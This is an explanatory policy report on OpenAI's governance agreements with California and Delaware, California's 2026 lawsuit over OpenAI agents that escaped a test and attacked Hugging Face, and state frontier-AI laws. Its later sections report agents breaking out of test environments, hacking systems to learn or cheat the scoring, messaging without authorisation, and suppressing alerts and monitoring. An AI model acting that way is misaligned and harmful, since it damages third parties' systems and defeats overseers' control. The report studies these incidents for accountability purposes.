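| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Who controls the company's board? | The nonprofit, which managed the whole business | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit appoints directors; it or two-thirds of shareholders can remove them |
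| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Who would govern AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety committee |
| What can attorneys general supervise? | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 specific commitments |

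The nonprofit's stake grew from a reported $30 billion in January 2025 to $130 billion at closing. Its percentage stake also rose, which is the better measure because much of the dollar growth reflects the company's rising valuation. In return, the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI hopes. The warrant partly replaces that claim by giving the nonprofit extra shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed when caution would be safer for the public.

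### What California obtained

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the nonprofit voted its 26 per cent against a removal, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. Even if they succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. The state appoints no directors, but the nonprofit's directors must use their powers for the mission, so an attorney general can sue if they install or keep company directors who work against it.

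OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. Delaware law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects. Suppose OpenAI has finished a model, its safety tests are ambiguous, and a two-month delay would cost a billion dollars in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could consider the lost sales when deciding whether to delay, but OpenAI's directors may not.

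The directors could still reach the same decision by arguing that it serves the mission. The memorandum requires OpenAI to follow its charter, a statement of principles that says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A director can therefore argue in good faith for a quick release. To show that money was the true reason, an attorney general would need records of what the directors discussed. Not For Private Gain asked both states to require the safety committee to record its reasons at the time of a decision, but the memorandum does not include this requirement.

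The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI set it up as an independent board committee in September 2024, so the memorandum protected an existing power. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The company must sign a contract giving the committee a right of approval over its safety and security actions, and must send Bonta a copy. The nonprofit must notify him before making any material change to the committee's authority. Under these terms, Bonta cannot halt a release himself, but he can ask why the committee did not, and can take the nonprofit's directors to court if he believes they put profit first.

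Members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available to answer his office's questions twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide "timely information" about its operations without waiting for a subpoena. However, the memorandum does not give the state access to the models, so the state's lawyers depend on what the executives tell them.

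The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice period starts only when the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts. The state cannot veto a change on its own authority, but three weeks would give it time to ask a judge for an injunction. Bonta can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review these transactions. This provision would cover a banker who examines a merger, but not an engineer who examines a training run.

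Bonta announced that OpenAI had committed to "remain right here in California". But the memorandum makes this promise subject to the directors' legal duties, and its notice requirement assumes that the headquarters could one day move. The memorandum also mentions the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, which would matter to a governor but have little to do with protecting a charity's assets.

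The memorandum sets no fine for breaching these terms and does not suspend releases after a breach. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which could presumably order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, because termination needs both parties' written consent. Bonta also reserved all his rights and made his decision not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so in theory he could reopen the whole restructuring if it had misled him. But few judges would want to undo the restructuring after investors had put tens of billions of dollars into the company.

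Some promises are also too loose to enforce. OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which it could do by making one small change a year. Its charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that this commitment is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

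### Delaware's version

Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments. Her statement differs mainly in having no equivalent of California's terms on OpenAI's headquarters and on charitable assets in the state. The California memorandum is an agreement that names a court for disputes, whereas Jennings made the commitments a condition of not objecting to the deal.

Delaware's legal position was probably stronger than California's, because the directors' duties come from Delaware law, even under the California memorandum. In a letter to Bonta dated 15 May 2025, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers mentioned disputes over the scope of his authority and over which state's law applied, but declined to argue them while the two sides were cooperating. No court therefore had to decide how far California could have gone alone. OpenAI also had less to gain from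 fighting California because Delaware was making the same demands.

Jennings also hired outside counsel and the financial adviser Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction, which gave her expertise that an attorney general's office seldom has. After the deal closed, she said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI needed to restructure soon. Mint reported that the $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would become debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit structure. In their May letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and that the money it did secure depended on "near-term structure changes". The lawyers were arguing for the deal, but they also showed Bonta how much a delay would hurt the company. Even an unsuccessful case by Bonta and Jennings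 might have lasted longer than investors were willing to wait, so a promise not to object was very valuable to OpenAI.

The same dependence limited what the officials could demand. The nonprofit's main asset was its interest in the business, which would have lost value if investors had left. OpenAI's lawyers argued that richer companies with no charitable mission might then build AGI instead. An official who took this argument seriously could not simply refuse the deal, which may be why both bargained over its terms. They lost most of their leverage when the deal closed. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment.

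Both sides agree that the attorneys general helped bring about the reversal of May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had made the decision after consulting civic leaders and engaging with both offices. OpenAI had an obvious motive to be polite to officials who were still reviewing it, but Jennings's office knew firsthand what it had asked for.

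The best evidence that the attorneys general steered OpenAI is the duty to ignore profit on safety questions and the quarterly meetings with state officials. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors is weaker evidence, because OpenAI might have kept it to prevent a takeover. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competitor, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. Control by the nonprofit protects the sitting directors as well as the mission, so they might have kept it for their own sake. That motive does not explain the safety duty or the meetings, since neither would help against Musk.

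The campaigners' influence is harder to establish. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not For Private Gain published an open letter. OpenAI reversed its plan within a month. But Jennings had begun her review the previous October, and Bonta had begun his investigation even earlier, so the spring campaign cannot have started either. The Economic Security Project describes EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, as one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation. This is the coalition's own claim, and Bonta's announcement that he had secured concessions begins with his own office's work.

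Comparing the campaigners' demands with the final terms gives only slight evidence of their influence. The April petitioners wanted the state to hand OpenAI's charitable assets to independent organisations. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The officials did neither. The final terms are closer to Not For Private Gain's letter of 12 May 2025, and the coalition says they address many of its concerns, though far from all. The officials may have taken ideas from that letter, or their own charity lawyers may have thought of them first. Drafts of the terms from before and after 12 May would help to settle this, but neither office has published any. The campaign probably made it harder for two elected officials to accept a weak settlement quietly, although nothing on the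 record proves this.

Musk's lawsuit did not persuade the officials. By mid-April 2025 Bonta's office had refused him relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Former OpenAI employees offered the court a brief supporting his case, which called nonprofit control crucial to the company's strategy. OpenAI's lawyers then quoted the brief to Bonta as evidence of how well the old structure had worked. At trial in 2026 Musk sought tens of billions of dollars and asked the court to undo the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The suit was more useful to the public as a source of evidence, because OpenAI's directors testified under oath.

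### The first year

When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had ever seen it impose its values on the business. The best evidence against this is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he told the court that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. But he gave no dates, so it is unclear whether this happened before or after the memorandum. Requesting a delay is also milder than ordering a halt, and there is no public record of the committee stopping a release outright.

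In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of Astra, a forthcoming model, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. This is the company's best-known slowdown, but the committee has not been shown to have caused it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. The company wrote those rules before the restructuring and could have followed them without any memorandum. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, despite promising a yearly review, and that the framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level.

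The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The memorandum explicitly lets the committee halt a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, before any release. The committee also oversees "model development", and its right to demand other safeguards might well extend to testing. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the point, or said whether the committee knew that agents had escaped their test environments before. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee has since overseen OpenAI's investigation. California opened its own investigation and later sued.

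Even with clear powers, the committee needs staff to help use them. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter described its scope as "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any staff assigned to help them, although the company must supply, free of charge, what the nonprofit reasonably needs. In court, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety". *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, March 2026) presented the nonprofit's first months as the start of putting significant resources to work. The nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5% of its stake in the company, which was then worth close to $200 billion.

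The memorandum also required the nonprofit to appoint, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who had led its research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions until 2021 and had since evaluated models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He kept his government post but will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government lost some of his expertise. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the two attorneys general and said their involvement had strengthened its governance. The memorandum required OpenAI to fill the seat, but not with a safety researcher. Public alarm after the attack may explain that choice.

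Critics think that one more director changes little. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If all 11 vote, Christiano and Kolter need the votes of four of the other nine to win. Those nine run the company as its directors and oversee it as directors of the charity. To address this dual role, the memorandum requires annual training on their duties. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain objects that two directors appointed in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Report Card points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, another executive and a director held shares.

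The critics' complaint that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. The Report Card bases it on a tax form whose description of the mission no longer includes the word "safely". But the form covers 2024, before the agreement, and the memorandum preserves the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, marks that commitment as kept.

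In September 2026, the coalition reviewed all 20 commitments. It found that OpenAI was clearly complying with five, and could only presume compliance with eight. It thought OpenAI may have breached three, including the duty to put the mission first on safety. The others were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. They included the company's first annual public report on its mission, which it had not published. The attorneys general may know much more from their meetings, but the public does not know how often they met or what they discussed. Not For Private Gain has none of the rights that tripartism would give it, so it can only read press releases and court transcripts and write to the officials again.

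OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the sale would materially reduce the nonprofit's special rights, both attorneys general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents. They would then regain some of their old leverage, because new investors would be waiting for the deal to close.

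## California's lawsuit against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The 2025 memorandum gave California regular meetings with OpenAI's executives but no right to inspect its models. Less than nine months later, in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. California sued in November under two laws that predate the AI industry by decades. The case will help decide whether a state can use general law to control what a developer does inside its own laboratory before release.

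### The attack

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed was isolated, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on these models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation and about 700 had joined the attack. No human told the agents to attack. OpenAI said they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

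Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI itself, but Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for roughly $13 billion. Nvidia sells OpenAI much of its computing hardware, so it has little reason to sue a large customer. A state attorney general has no customer to protect, although California's budget benefits from OpenAI's growth.

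### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general responded first, with a letter in August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, the coalition also wanted OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the testing until the company could show that the testing was safe. The office incorrectly wrote that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when the agents had escaped during a test.

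The letter could not force OpenAI to answer, but Bonta had more power to do so. He opened a formal investigation by early September and said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) in Shopifreaks, a newsletter relaying Politico. On 30 September he served an investigative subpoena, which he can ask a court to enforce. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he claimed that developers have a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. He was the latest of several officials to subpoena OpenAI, according to Grande's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (2026), and Delaware has also subpoenaed the company.

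The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. Myrow says the inquiry followed the attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the agency was already worried about something else. Such inquiries can take years.

Other state cases concern what ChatGPT says to its users. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about issues including its treatment of minors and its handling of health data (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Florida sued the same month, and at least eight states had sued by November. The Florida Attorney General's Office, like California, calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, so courts in both states may have to decide how far that doctrine reaches.

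Bonta filed his suit in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the foundation controls. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, drawing on the BBC, describes it as the first suit of its kind by an American state. On 22 November Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had tested this or any other claim in the case.

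### Whether a laboratory test can be a public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition that harms the public, such as a factory's fumes or a blocked road. California's Civil Code covers anything injurious to health, offensive to the senses or obstructive to the free use of property, if it interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. The state has to prove four things:

1. OpenAI created the condition or allowed it to exist.
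2. The condition affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once.
3. The harm is substantial and outweighs the social value of the conduct.
4. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

The alleged nuisance in this case is the way OpenAI tests its models. Legislators wrote the nuisance statute in the nineteenth century, mainly with land in mind, and judges disagree about how broadly it applies. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of lawful products. California's courts do not have to follow that ruling. The paint case also helps Bonta because it depended on what the companies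 knew, and he alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

It is harder for the state to show that enough people were affected, because the July attack hit one company. The California Attorney General's Office answers that OpenAI's agents have also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It adds that any product relying on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk next time. But a risk to everyone is different from harm to many people. In 1994 a California appeals court rejected a private nuisance claim by neighbours of an airport's fuel tanks because it rested only on their fear of an explosion. In the eighteenth century, however, English judges treated large stores of gunpowder near houses as a public nuisance even when they had not exploded. A judge who sees the repeated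 escapes as evidence that the danger is real will find the gunpowder cases more persuasive than the fuel tank case.

The third element requires the court to weigh harm against social value. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI can reply that dangerous models need testing more than others. Bonta complains that the company removes protections from its models during experiments, but a developer cannot learn how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. A ruling against testing in general could therefore leave the public less safe. The state has a better argument if it compares running the same test with and without a secure environment and human monitoring. The social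 value of omitting those precautions is only the time and money saved, which the potential harm outweighs much more easily.

Causation depends on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack, since the agents chose their target without instructions. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and notes that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. General warnings do not prove that OpenAI expected this test to go wrong. The stronger allegation is that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI's internal records from late June and early July would show who saw those signs and what they did about them.

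### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Hacking laws are the obvious candidates, because OpenAI's agents allegedly entered other people's systems without permission. But these laws generally require the intrusion to be knowing, and OpenAI says it found out afterwards. The state would have to show that somebody at the company knew enough at the time, or persuade the judge that running the test despite the warning signs counts as knowledge.

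Unfairness is a looser standard, and California courts have used several tests for it. One weighs the harm to the victims against the reasons for the practice, so the state's argument would largely repeat its nuisance argument. If the judge thinks nuisance law is a poor fit for computer systems, the state could still win on unfairness with much of the same evidence.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while breaking its own internal policies. Fraud is probably the state's safest claim, since it can compare each statement with what the company was doing at the time. OpenAI may object that customers choose ChatGPT for what it does and ignore how the company tests unreleased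 models. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court allowed that case to proceed in 2002, but Nike settled before trial. Vague assurances such as "appropriate safeguards" will be harder to prove false than specific ones about constant monitoring.

The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. SB 53 would have been an awkward main basis for the suit because it treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. The 2025 memorandum sets no fine, and a breach of its safety duty would be hard to prove. The general laws let Bonta challenge the company's conduct directly and also ask for money.

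### How many violations

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The statute does not define a violation, so the judge has to decide what counts as one. In the table, the number of customers is hypothetical, and the other two numbers come from the allegations.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for each defendant | Maximum for both |
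|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI disclosed | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| A Californian who received a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The first two totals would be negligible for a company that signed a $20 billion contract for chips. The third would be a serious penalty, and there is some precedent for it. In 1973 the California Supreme Court counted victims when it considered penalties for a company that had used deception to sell encyclopedias. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications about its pelvic implants. Both cases concerned deception, which gives the state another reason to concentrate on what OpenAI told the public. The state would still need evidence of how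 many Californians the statements reached, and the judge must consider how serious and deliberate the violations were and how much the defendant can afford.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. These may be hard to identify because the test that led to the attack generated no sales. The state would have to show that OpenAI saved money or released a product sooner by skimping on safeguards.

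### What a judge could order

An injunction could matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The judge would have to be much more specific, because a court can hold a company in contempt only for breaking an order that it could understand. An order to "test safely" would be too vague, but an order to cut a particular class of tests off from the internet, have a person watch them and report every escape within a day would be clear enough to enforce. An order that specific might become outdated within months, so the parties would have to keep returning to court to revise it.

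Few judges know how to secure an AI test, so the court could appoint an independent expert to inspect OpenAI's systems and report back, perhaps at the company's expense. This would give the state an inspector with access to the test environments, which it failed to get in the memorandum. The nuisance claim also allows the court to order abatement, which means removing the danger. In the lead paint case, the trial court ordered the companies to pay into a fund for making homes safe. California could similarly ask OpenAI to help pay for protecting the systems its agents might attack, since Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay for this.

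The most drastic order would stop OpenAI from testing its most capable models until it met the court's conditions. A judge would probably hesitate to do this without strong evidence of immediate danger, because large sums are at stake and rivals might move ahead. Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked for more. Days before California sued, they brought their own case to make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX pause development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav that relays MediaPost's reporting.

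### The answers OpenAI did not give

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear what most of these incidents were. Bonta said they involved access to other companies' networks and websites, but International Business Times UK cautions that they are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that copied medical records might each count as one incident. The state can't tell how serious the problem is until it knows what OpenAI counted.

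Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to supply those details. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Those messages would show what OpenAI told others about some of the incidents, but not what its engineers knew beforehand. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has identified no other incident as severe as the July attack. The state disputes this and points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

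Both sides could be describing the same events accurately. A company chooses what to present in its briefings, so it can give several long ones and still leave out the documents an investigator wants. OpenAI's claim about severity has the same weakness, since it rests on records the state says it has not seen.

OpenAI's records may be incomplete. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of the complaint. If an agent hid what it was doing, OpenAI could hand over every file it has and the state would still not learn of the incident. Investigators therefore need evidence from other sources. Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its own systems, and other victims may have useful logs. Employees may know of incidents that were never formally reported, and Bonta has publicly asked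 anyone with information to come forward. Pressure from employees has already given the state some material for his complaint, which quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI staff about an "irreversible loss of control".

The lawsuit gives California more power to get answers than the subpoena did. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must disclose evidence, the state can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and the judge can punish a refusal. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. She adds that the public may never see it if the parties settle before trial. OpenAI has a motive to settle because it filed confidential papers for a share sale in June, and new investors will want to know what the case might cost. A settlement could still include public reporting if Bonta insists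 on it.

### OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the suit appears to single out his company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Other developers have had similar failures. Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration in a test that an outside contractor ran, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed attacks by their models, TRT Haber reports.

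This is a fair complaint about priorities, but a weak legal defence. An attorney general can choose which company to sue first, and violations by other companies would not excuse OpenAI's. Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The size of the July attack, the 80 admitted losses of control and the dispute over documents are more likely reasons for choosing OpenAI than the location of its headquarters, since Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in California.

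The reply could even help the state, because if every major developer has lost control of its agents, an escape looks like an ordinary hazard that a careful company would prepare for. But Meta disclosed its case after the July attack, so the disclosure isn't evidence of what OpenAI should have known before the attack.

Suing one company creates a practical problem, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, which could continue to test as they liked. A trial court's ruling would not bind other judges either, although an appeals court's ruling would bind trial courts throughout California. Myrow suggests that rivals might take a ruling as a signal. That would be reasonable, because Bonta could bring the same claims against them.

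### What changed before any court acted

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards before California sued. The company says it also published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Outsiders can read the reports, but they have to take the company's word for how well the new safeguards work.

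OpenAI also slowed its own work. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

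| 2026 | OpenAI | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| July | Announces on the 21st that its agents attacked Hugging Face | |
| August | Announces a two-week pause on the 18th; ends the hold on its largest run on the 28th | Fifteen attorneys general send their letter |
| Early September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd | California opens its investigation |
| Late September | Pauses more work by the 25th; plans to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra become public on the 28th | California serves its subpoena on the 30th; an official confirms the federal inquiry the same day |
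| November | | California sues on the 16th |

These dates rule out the lawsuit and the California subpoena as direct causes of any of the pauses. The August pause came before California's formal investigation. The letter from the 15 attorneys general, who wanted the testing to stop, might have contributed to that pause, but OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to pause after discovering that it had attacked another company. The September decisions came after Bonta had opened his investigation, so fear of what he might find could have contributed. However, each decision followed a specific failure in OpenAI's training or tests, which is a simpler explanation.

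Discovery may produce internal messages that could show whether OpenAI's managers discussed the attorneys general when they decided to pause. Until then, the pauses are poor evidence that democratic governments steered the company. OpenAI could also end the pauses when it chose. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after lifting the hold on its largest training run, and in September it said it would resume the paused work once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Under an injunction, it would also have to convince a judge before resuming.

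## State laws on frontier AI from SB 1047 to SB 813

The general laws behind California's lawsuit mostly let a court respond after something has gone wrong. A legislature can also impose duties on developers in advance, and California's legislature has tried repeatedly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in 2024. He signed SB 53, a much weaker bill, in 2025 and SB 813, which set up a voluntary auditing scheme, in 2026. Two months later, his advisers recommended compulsory duties similar to some of those in SB 1047.

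### What the 2024 veto stopped

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

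Developers would also have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, that would have counted as an incident even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have qualified.

Anthropic won several changes to SB 1047 in August 2024. Wiener dropped a proposed state division to supervise developers and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

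In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size rather than by use, which could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a working group to study the subject and recommend best practices, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have changed his mind because the working group had defended computing thresholds as a practical starting point, but the duties attached to the threshold had also become much lighter.

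### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom chose the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes to lead the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, explains that officials risk entrenching rules that don't work if they regulate early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose evidence about their models gives legislators better information when they write the next one.

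Few people can design such laws, and both AI developers and government want to hire them. According to the contributor list in *Trust but Verify*, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing power. In July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had added disclosure duties based on the working group's recommendations. The July version also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

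Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, although it would have preferred a federal law, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European requirements as complying with California's. The enacted law includes a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal rule on incident reports if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

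### How SB 53 works

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety rules and then makes those rules binding. The legislature set no minimum level of safety that the rules must meet. The company's published framework must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover models used only internally. The company has to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it.

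Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model no later than the model's release. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the statute, which ETO AGORA reproduces, the incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. La Nación lists the possible causes as if each were enough by itself.

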